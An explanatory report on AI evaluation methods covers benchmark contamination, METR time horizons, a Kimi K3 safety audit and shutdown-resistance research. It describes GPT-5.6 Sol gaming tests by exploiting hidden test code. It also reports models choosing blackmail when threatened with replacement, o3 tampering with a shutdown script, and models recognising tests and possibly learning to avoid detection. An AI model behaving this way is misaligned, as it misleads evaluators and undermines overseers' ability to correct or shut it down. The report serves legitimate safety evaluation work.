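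The ranking based on the paraphrases was almost identical to the ranking based on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng also tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and one fell 17 places on a maths benchmark when ranked on the paraphrases, while a model trained only on legitimate practice material did not fall. Among 188 combinations of public model and benchmark, they found only three cases of unequal contamination that a second set of fresh questions confirmed.

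This is good evidence about the order of those models but little evidence about the level of their scores, because the method measures each model against a reference and cannot detect contamination that is the same for all of them. The researchers cite earlier work that estimates the inflation at between a few points and 20. The 47 models also range from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among a few leading models with nearly equal scores. The researchers also warn that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, can keep tests of this kind from detecting memorization.

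Unequal contamination can reverse the ranking of two models when a benchmark has broken tasks. Suppose model A passes 90% of sound tasks and 20% of broken ones, while model B passes 80% of sound tasks and 60% of broken ones because it has memorized their solutions. If 30% of the tasks are broken, A scores 69% and B scores 74%, so B ranks higher even though A is better at the sound tasks.

FrontierMath allows a more direct check of a single model. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems outside Tier 4, while Epoch AI holds back the other 53. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +25 points, which does not rule out a large advantage. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI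 can see and 55% of the others, which makes a large leak less likely.

Epoch AI did find one questionable success. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper. The answer was correct, but it is weak evidence that the model could have done the mathematics itself.

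### An audit of failures only

Computer-use agents, models that operate websites and desktop programs, pose a similar scoring problem because tasks often have several correct solutions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded runs that the software of five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two LLM judges looked at every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the judges disagreed.

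The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs, the agent had completed the task but the scoring software rejected the result. In seven, the task was impossible, for example because it asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. The error rate depended on who judged the runs. For the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, it ranged from 7.7% for one LLM judge to 20.2% for one human group.

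Dong and colleagues did not review any runs that the software had scored as successes, so they could not estimate how many of those scores were wrong. Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 tasks. If 10.7% of its 400 failures were really successes, as in the audited sample, its corrected score is 64.3%. But if 10% of its 600 passes were also wrong, the corrected score is 58.3%, which is lower than the original 60%.

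The audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation, since OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed. Checking only failures can only correct scores upwards. Checking a random sample of all the results would avoid this, and evaluators could still check extra failures if they kept them separate from the sample.

### Levels and risk thresholds

Someone choosing between two coding assistants may need only their ranking, so an error that affects both models equally does little harm. Risk thresholds, however, are usually absolute. For example, a model can reach Anthropic's CB-1 level for chemical and biological weapons even if other models would be more helpful to someone building such weapons.

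Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete 80% of realistic software tasks. It tests two models on 100 tasks, 30 of which reject every correct answer. One model passes 60 tasks and the other passes 55, so both seem well below the threshold. But on the 70 sound tasks, the first model's pass rate is 86% and the second's is 79%. The ranking is the same, but the first model has crossed the threshold, and the company would release it without the safeguards if it relied on the scores from all 100 tasks.

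Contamination can cause the opposite mistake by making a model look more capable than it is. The two errors can partly cancel, leaving a score that looks reasonable. The model's score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro is compatible with anything from 72% to 100% on the sound tasks, so it could not show whether the model was above or below an 80% threshold.

Comparing the new model with a reference model known to be below the threshold would help, but only if both are tested on the same version of the benchmark. A 50% threshold set for the old FrontierMath Tier 4 would be too low for the new version, where GPT-5.4 Pro might exceed it without any improvement in ability.

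## GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and the scoring of cheating

A model can pass a SWE-bench Pro task by copying the original fix from the project's history, and evaluators then have to decide whether that pass counts. In June 2026, METR's headline result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its 50% time horizon, depended on a similar decision. The 50% time horizon is roughly the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

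### From human working times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. METR describes the procedure on its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly relies on expert estimates. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

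The model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR records the share of attempts that succeed. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to these success rates:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here t is the length of a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The software finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

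This formula is nearly the same as the one in item response theory, but it replaces the unknown difficulty of each item with the time humans take to complete the task. METR can therefore place a single model on the scale without comparing it with another.

A time horizon only works as a measure if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked this on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for models hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

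A model's success rate can also vary widely across tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

### What METR counted as cheating

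*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

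METR normally uses LLMs, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs in which the model may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. If all three methods miss a successful cheating run, it keeps its original score and counts as a success, however METR scores the cheating it detects.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold, though METR's post does not give the rate. METR says the rate can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the cheating benchmark CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Different instructions might therefore have produced a measurement of the same model that was less affected by cheating.

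### The same runs under three rules

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose the model attempts one long task eight times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly twice, and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard those runs. If the model cheats in all eight attempts, counting cheating as failure gives 0%, counting it as success gives 100%, and discarding the runs leaves no data.

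The standard rule is useful to a customer who wants to know how long a task can be before the model is more likely than not to fail to deliver legitimate work. It may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly.

If cheating counts as success, the time horizon measures the length of tasks the model can get past the scoring software by any means. Finding an exploit takes skill, which matters in a cybersecurity assessment. But finding the answer to a 20-hour task may take a model no more effort than finding the answer to a 2-hour one, so the time a human would need no longer indicates how hard the model's achievement was. An estimate of 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates into nearly seven working weeks, is therefore not evidence that the model can do seven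 weeks of programming.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated gives its true rate of honest success only if cheating is unrelated to whether it would have succeeded honestly. Suppose the model can honestly solve a task in 40 of 100 runs and cheats only when it is stuck, in 45 of the other 60. Discarding those 45 leaves 40 successes in 55 runs, or 73%, while the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives the correct 40%. If the model instead cheats in a random half of its runs without trying the task first, the standard rule gives 20% and discarding gives the correct 40%.

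The right scoring rule therefore depends on why the model cheats, which evaluators can't tell from the marks alone. They could check the transcripts for an honest attempt before the exploit, or close the loophole and rerun the task, as Cursor did when it sealed the project records for SWE-bench Pro.

Discarding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about its horizon. As a result, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, almost six years of full-time work.

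The choice of rule had made a smaller difference to an earlier result, GPT-5.4's time horizon. According to Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, that horizon was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when exploits counted as successes.

### A judgement without a robust horizon

METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

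For this it relied on scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in what AI models can do. Together these suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

The conclusion is plausible, but a direct measurement by METR would have been better evidence than either the benchmark scores or the trend. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model was under assessment. The trend is a reason to expect a typical improvement, but the test was supposed to detect a model that departed sharply from the trend. The argument also depends on the assumption that the best existing models could not automate AI research.

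In METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon did support the conclusion. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The lower end of GPT-5.6 Sol's standard interval is about as high as the upper end of the older model's.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the June post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

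GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents during internal use and reported them. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. That inference is reasonable for careless misbehaviour but weaker for a model that conceals its misbehaviour well. METR acknowledges this, and says it could be more concerned if a future model's misbehaviour were much less visible, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

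In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR later studied AI's contribution to research more directly, at a different company and with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted with the research and that fully autonomous contributions were not the main driver. This fits the June judgement, since even newer models had not taken over the work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of it.

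### The correction of March 2026

Three months before the GPT-5.6 Sol post, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. In a note on the impact of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that the software had subtracted a penalty of β² from the measure of fit, which biased the fit toward flatter curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise in the data, but here the penalty distorted the result.

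A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the upper part of the curve. The horizon then depends on how quickly the curve falls from there. Suppose the data show that a model completes 80% of 2-hour tasks. According to the formula, its horizon is

h = 2 × 4^(1/β) hours

With β = 1, this gives 8 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve to β = 0.9, the horizon rises to 9.3 hours, even though the model's behavior has not changed. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the horizon.

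METR effectively removed the penalty on 3 March, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 still had the longest horizon, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Since the cut was at most 20%, its earlier horizon was no more than about 15 hours.

The note also tested how much other defensible choices would change the horizon of Opus 4.6:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
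|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, in the second row, giving the model better results reduces its horizon by a quarter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. One failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success adds about as much penalty as ten failures where it predicts 50%. The software therefore flattens the whole curve to reduce the penalty from the easy failures, and the flatter curve crosses 50% later. Once those failures are gone, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% earlier.

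The adjustment for human times corrects for errors in METR's estimates of task length. METR's researcher estimated that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest tend to be those whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, the researcher added more random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no error. The method is rough, and the researcher does not rule out a true reduction of zero or of as much as 60%.

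Restricting the suite to private tasks lowered the horizon by 40%, mostly because it removed five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on four of these than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects that the drop reflects the large effect a few tasks can have on the estimate, rather than contamination.

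All these changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours is probably too high. A version of the curve with the same slope for every model predicted unseen tasks better than the standard one, and it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours. The correction and the alternatives change the best guess, but the 95% interval was already wide enough to include every value in the table. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

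### Horizons beyond the longest task

The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model completed some of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit on its ability. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The human times for the longest tasks are also the least well supported. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

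A horizon of 71 or 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation. METR has no tasks of that length, so the software continues the curve until it would reach 50%. Small differences in success rates then become large differences in hours. The published results for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model that completes 42% of 20-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that completes 83% has a horizon of about 270 hours. Doubling the success rate multiplies the horizon by 24. (GPT-5.6 Sol's own curves will have had other slopes, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

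A single task can have a similar effect. If the only evidence were five 20-hour tasks, completing two would put the horizon at about 10 hours, and completing three would put it at about 39 hours. The shorter tasks in the real suite limit such jumps but cannot replace the missing long ones. Since May 2026, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The same weakness existed at shorter lengths when models were less capable. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, a range in which METR's data then included only 14 tasks. Adding tasks helps. When Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take 8 hours or longer, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

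### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR released a further update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review.

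*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That makes 270 hours even less credible as a measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, can do without cheating, although horizons from two different suites are not strictly comparable. The longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, but the human times for them are again estimates, so the errors that METR's researcher described in March may still affect the results.

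Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, Newsroom America also reports that the best models had moved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has likewise found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The essay mainly criticizes how forecasters use the horizons. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's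 job. An assessment of whether a model could automate AI research also has to cover how well the model chooses problems and judges results, which even an accurate horizon on programming tasks does not measure.

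## Kimi K3 tested through two providers

METR got three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring one set of runs under different rules. The choice of provider can matter as much. Anyone can download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so several companies offer it with their own settings and filters. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested it through two of these providers. K3 chose blackmail in 4% of runs through one and in 22% to 26% through the other.

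Agarwal did the audit alone and self-published it under the name Anzen Research. Agarwal sent the findings to Moonshot AI four days before publication and had received no reply by publication. Agarwal describes all the logs as public, but also notes that the question-by-question logs of K3's knowledge tests are not. The figures here are Agarwal's and were not recalculated from the logs.

### The two configurations

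In the first configuration, Agarwal used Moonshot's hosted version of K3 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Reasoning was on, so the model wrote out its thoughts before answering, and Moonshot's filter was active. In the second, Agarwal used the official weights on servers run by Together AI, a hosting company, with reasoning off and no filter. Each test was a single exchange without tools, at the provider's default settings.

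The blackmail scenario comes from Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment". A model that handles email for a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Agarwal ran this scenario 100 times in each configuration. The audit also used XSTest's harmless and harmful requests, a test of whether the model will try to persuade people of harmful things, and MASK, which tests whether a model stays truthful when the prompt gives it a reason to lie.

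| Measure | Moonshot, reasoning on, filter | Together AI, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the scorer |
| Honesty (MASK) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4.0% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts to persuade people of plainly harmful things | 0% | 58% |

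Chance does not explain the gap in blackmail rates. Even with the lower of the two scores, the difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 27. Agarwal concludes that any figure for K3's misalignment that comes from a single configuration is misleading, and the data support this.

### Empty responses counted as refusals

Moonshot's service returned empty responses to most of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the scoring counted these as refusals, giving a refusal rate of 70%. Agarwal attributes the empty responses to Moonshot's filter and says the 70% measures the filter, not the model.

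The other figures allow a rough estimate of how much the filter would have to block. Suppose it empties a share f of the responses, and K3 refuses 4% of the remaining requests, as it did on Together AI's servers. Then

f + (1 − f) × 0.04 = 0.70

which gives an f of about 69%. The same calculation for harmful requests gives about 85%. A filter like that would barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. (The calculation assumes that reasoning does not change how often K3 itself refuses.)

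The 70% is accurate for a customer who sends such requests to Moonshot through OpenRouter, whatever its cause. It doesn't accurately describe the model's judgement, and it doesn't apply to someone who downloads the weights.

The filter may not be the only cause of the empty responses. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty responses because of technical faults. K3 also sends its reasoning and its answer separately, so a response that reaches its length limit during the reasoning would contain no answer. Agarwal does not explain how the audit ruled this out, but the logs may record why each response ended.

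Empty responses have the opposite effect on a test of dangerous knowledge, where they make a model look ignorant. WMDP-bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone develop weapons. Moonshot's service returned nothing for 93.1% of the questions that Agarwal classes as benign. If these empty responses had counted as wrong answers, K3 could have scored at most 6.9% on the benign questions. Its reported score on the whole test is 88.9%, the highest of the four models in the audit.

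Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the comparison models, scored 26.4% on WMDP-bio, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. A filter had blocked 757 of its responses, and the model got 65.1% of the other 516 questions right. Neither figure measures the model's knowledge of the full set, because the filter may have blocked responses to the most specialized questions.

Agarwal gives a 95% interval of 62.4% to 67.7% for the corrected score. That width is right for 1,273 answers, but with 516 answers the interval would be about 61% to 69%. The audit also ranks the three comparison models with a version of the θ − b formula from item response theory, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes last. The ranking uses all 1,273 questions, so it appears to count blocked responses as wrong answers. If so, it has the same filter artifact that Agarwal corrected in the raw score.

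OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for "prohibitive biological use" after Agarwal ran WMDP-bio, a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and did some related grading. Agarwal searched the logs and found no response that the flag had altered, but an auditor without an agreement with the provider could lose access halfway through a test.

### Several differences at once

Agarwal attributes the gap in refusals to the filter and the gaps in blackmail and honesty to reasoning. But the filter and the reasoning setting both differed between the two providers, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The default sampling settings and numerical precision may also have differed. Together AI ran the weights in a compressed format, and Agarwal does not report which format Moonshot used.

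The filter could in principle have produced the high honesty score. If the scoring treats an empty response as "no lie" and K3's true honesty is 0.508 in both configurations, the filter would have to empty about 88% of the responses to raise the score to 0.94. That is a high share for questions that are mostly not about dangerous subjects. The number of empty MASK responses would settle the question, but the audit does not report it.

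The filter is a less likely explanation for the low blackmail rate. Agarwal read 100 of K3's records by hand, apparently those from the blackmail runs on Moonshot's service, and found that every one contained a comment by the model about being tested. The records therefore weren't empty, although the filter could still have removed a final answer.

Agarwal could have checked whether reasoning explained the difference by repeating the blackmail test on the same servers with reasoning on. Together AI's *Kimi K3 quickstart* gives maximum reasoning as the default and suggests switching it off for trivial requests. A rate near 4% would have suggested that reasoning was the cause, and a rate near 22% would have suggested the filter or another difference between the hosts.

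The reverse test, with reasoning off on Moonshot's service, is not possible. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, tells users who want to switch off reasoning, "You can't — K3 always thinks." The 22% to 26% therefore comes from a mode that the developer does not offer and perhaps did not train the model for. The result still matters to Together AI's customers and to anyone who runs the weights, because they can use that mode.

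### What a lower bound means

Agarwal describes the results from Moonshot's service as a lower bound on K3's misbehaviour, because weak elicitation can leave some of it hidden.

This works well for abilities. A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can, and better tools or prompts could only reveal more ability. For example, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares earlier open models with closed ones, says its results probably underestimate the open models slightly because AISI did not try to optimize their performance.

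A tendency is harder to bound because its rate depends on the conditions. K3's measured blackmail rate was 4% on Moonshot's service in one scenario. That is a lower bound for other users only if no other configuration lowers the rate, and testing two configurations cannot establish that. For instance, K3 might blackmail less often on Together AI's servers with reasoning on than it did on Moonshot's.

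### The comparison models

| Model | Blackmail | Honesty (MASK) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.85 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3, Together AI | 22% or 26% | 0.508 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 0.43 |

The other models' rates help to interpret K3's low rates, as in Anthropic's test of sandbox escapes. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 98% shows that the scenario can lead to blackmail and that the scoring can detect it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0% shows that the scenario doesn't force every model into blackmail. All of K3's rates are much closer to Claude's than to DeepSeek's.

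The comparison with GPT-4o is less stable. On Moonshot's service, K3's rate is 9 points lower than GPT-4o's (interval about 1 to 17). On Together AI's servers, it is 9 points higher according to an automatic classifier (interval about −2 to 20) and 13 points higher according to an LLM judge (interval about 2 to 24). K3 therefore looks better than GPT-4o, indistinguishable from it, or worse, depending on the provider and scorer. Its honesty rank also changes from first of the four models to third.

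Each comparison model ran in only one configuration, so its rate might also change in another. A change of provider is unlikely to turn DeepSeek's 98% into a low rate, but it could easily reverse the order of GPT-4o and K3.

The comparison models also rank differently on the blackmail test than on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks (a lower score means more resistance). DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best StrongREJECT score (0.032) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the worst (0.203). K3 scored 0.048 and GPT-4o 0.053. Agarwal does not specify K3's configuration for this test, which matters because empty responses would probably lower the score.

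### One scenario and some mismatched figures

All the blackmail rates come from one scenario, so each set of 100 runs is a single cluster. K3's rate of 4% has a 95% interval of 1.1% to 9.9%, which only accounts for variation between runs of that scenario.

How often K3 misbehaved in Agarwal's tests depended heavily on the scenario. On Together AI's servers, K3 never leaked information in 100 runs of a second scenario and never let a person die in 100 runs of a third. Averaging these with the 22% from the first scenario gives about 7%. With each scenario treated as one cluster, the 95% interval from the t distribution runs from below zero to 39%. Three scenarios are therefore too few to estimate precisely how often K3 would misbehave in other situations.

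Some figures in the audit also conflict. The appendix gives 22% to 26% as the range of blackmail rates across the two configurations, while the main text reports both figures for Together AI. For XSTest, the appendix gives 44.2% for unsafe prompts and 98% for safe ones, which matches neither configuration. The main text lists 250 harmful XSTest prompts, but no whole number of refusals out of 250 gives a refusal rate of 86.5%. That rate would fit 173 refusals out of 200.

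The appendix also lists 6,365 responses for WMDP-bio, exactly five times the number of questions, and a score of 89.1% instead of the main text's 88.9%. The appendix probably counts five answers to each question. The main text's interval, from 87.1% to 90.6%, is the right width for 1,273 questions, so Agarwal doesn't seem to have treated the repeated answers as independent.

None of these errors would close the gaps between the two configurations, but they make it harder to rely on any one number until someone recomputes it from the logs.

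### When every label is "yes"

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Agarwal counted it only when the model stated it explicitly. Both LLM judges found such a statement in 69% of K3's records from Moonshot's service. K3's rate on Together AI's servers was 91% for blackmail, 98% for the scenario with a death and 36% for leaking. The rate was 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0% for GPT-4o.

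To check the judges, Agarwal labelled 100 records without seeing the judges' verdicts and marked every one as aware. GPT-5.4 had marked 93 of them as aware, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had marked 73. Agarwal attributes the misses to software that cut the records off after 6,000 characters.

The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, fails on a sample like this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

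κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

If the human labels every case "yes", a judge that labels 93% of them "yes" agrees with the human in 93% of cases, which is also the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is therefore zero, as it would be for any imperfect judge. For a perfect judge it would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Agarwal therefore reports an adjusted measure, 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.86 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the sample contains no records that a human labelled "no", so a judge that always answered "yes" would get a perfect 1. The check can show how often the judges miss awareness, but not how often they report it when it is absent.

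The comparison models partly fill this gap. The judges flagged almost none of the responses from GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so they do not flag awareness in every response. Kappa between the two judges can also be calculated, because both gave some "no" labels. They agreed on 72 of the 100 records, but about 70 agreements would be expected by chance, so kappa is only about 0.07. A better check would be to have a second person label a mixture of records from all four models.

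K3's awareness of being tested seems real but may be narrow. It used the phrase "agentic misalignment" in 42 of the 100 records and named Anthropic in 53. This suggests that its training data included descriptions of this published test, and it might not recognize a new test as easily. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, measured 60% awareness in an earlier model, Kimi K2.6. That figure comes from a different test, so it doesn't show whether awareness has risen.

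K3 sometimes resorted to blackmail even when it recognized the scenario as a test. In 100 runs of the blackmail scenario on Together AI's servers, the classifier counted 22 cases of blackmail. K3 did not say it was being tested in at most 9 of those runs, so at least 13 of the blackmail cases came from runs in which it did.

### Other evidence on K3 and its family

The British and American government institutes tested what K3 can do in a cyberattack, which Agarwal's audit hardly covers. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

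The institutes also had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

That one success shows that K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help, given initial access. How reliably it can do this is unclear, because one success in 10 attempts gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 45% for the success rate. Zero successes in 41 tasks is likewise compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and all 41 tasks concern one piece of software. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. They therefore based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and gave it a wider interval than the other models.

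The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Khanna (2026), a letter from a member of Congress to the US Commerce Department, quotes this finding. The finding could be consistent with a filter that blocks most harmless requests, because the filter may target biology more than hacking, or the institutes may have accessed the model another way.

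For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran K3 on its own servers, so no provider's filter was involved. K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, but it solved none in the harder FrontierCyber. This supports the institutes' view that K3 is ahead of earlier open models and behind the best closed ones. Irregular does not give the number of attempts, so its results cannot narrow the institutes' intervals.

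None of these cyber tests can show whether K3 would blackmail anyone, because the evaluators told it to attack. A low blackmail rate would also do little to reassure a network's owner, because an attacker can ask K3 for help.

Evidence from earlier Kimi models is even less direct. Agarwal cites *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues (2026). That evaluation can reveal problems to look for in K3, but it cannot confirm either the 4% or the 26%, because Moonshot AI changed the architecture and the training. To find out whether K3 behaves better than K2.5, evaluators would have to run both models on the same scenarios, with the same reasoning setting and filter.

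They would also have to use the same language. When CAISI, the American institute, tested another predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

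## Shutdown resistance and the control for unclear instructions

Blackmail alone doesn't establish that a model is trying to protect itself, even when the target is the executive who plans to replace it. Researchers disagreed about a similar case in 2025, after Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 and some other models had interfered with a script that was about to shut down their computer. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggested that models might be developing a "survival drive". Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by rewriting the instructions.

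### The original experiments

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes a test by Palisade in which a model solves a series of simple maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a notice warns that the computer is about to shut down. If the model complies, it is cut off before it can finish. It can instead tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. Palisade counted successful tampering as resistance.

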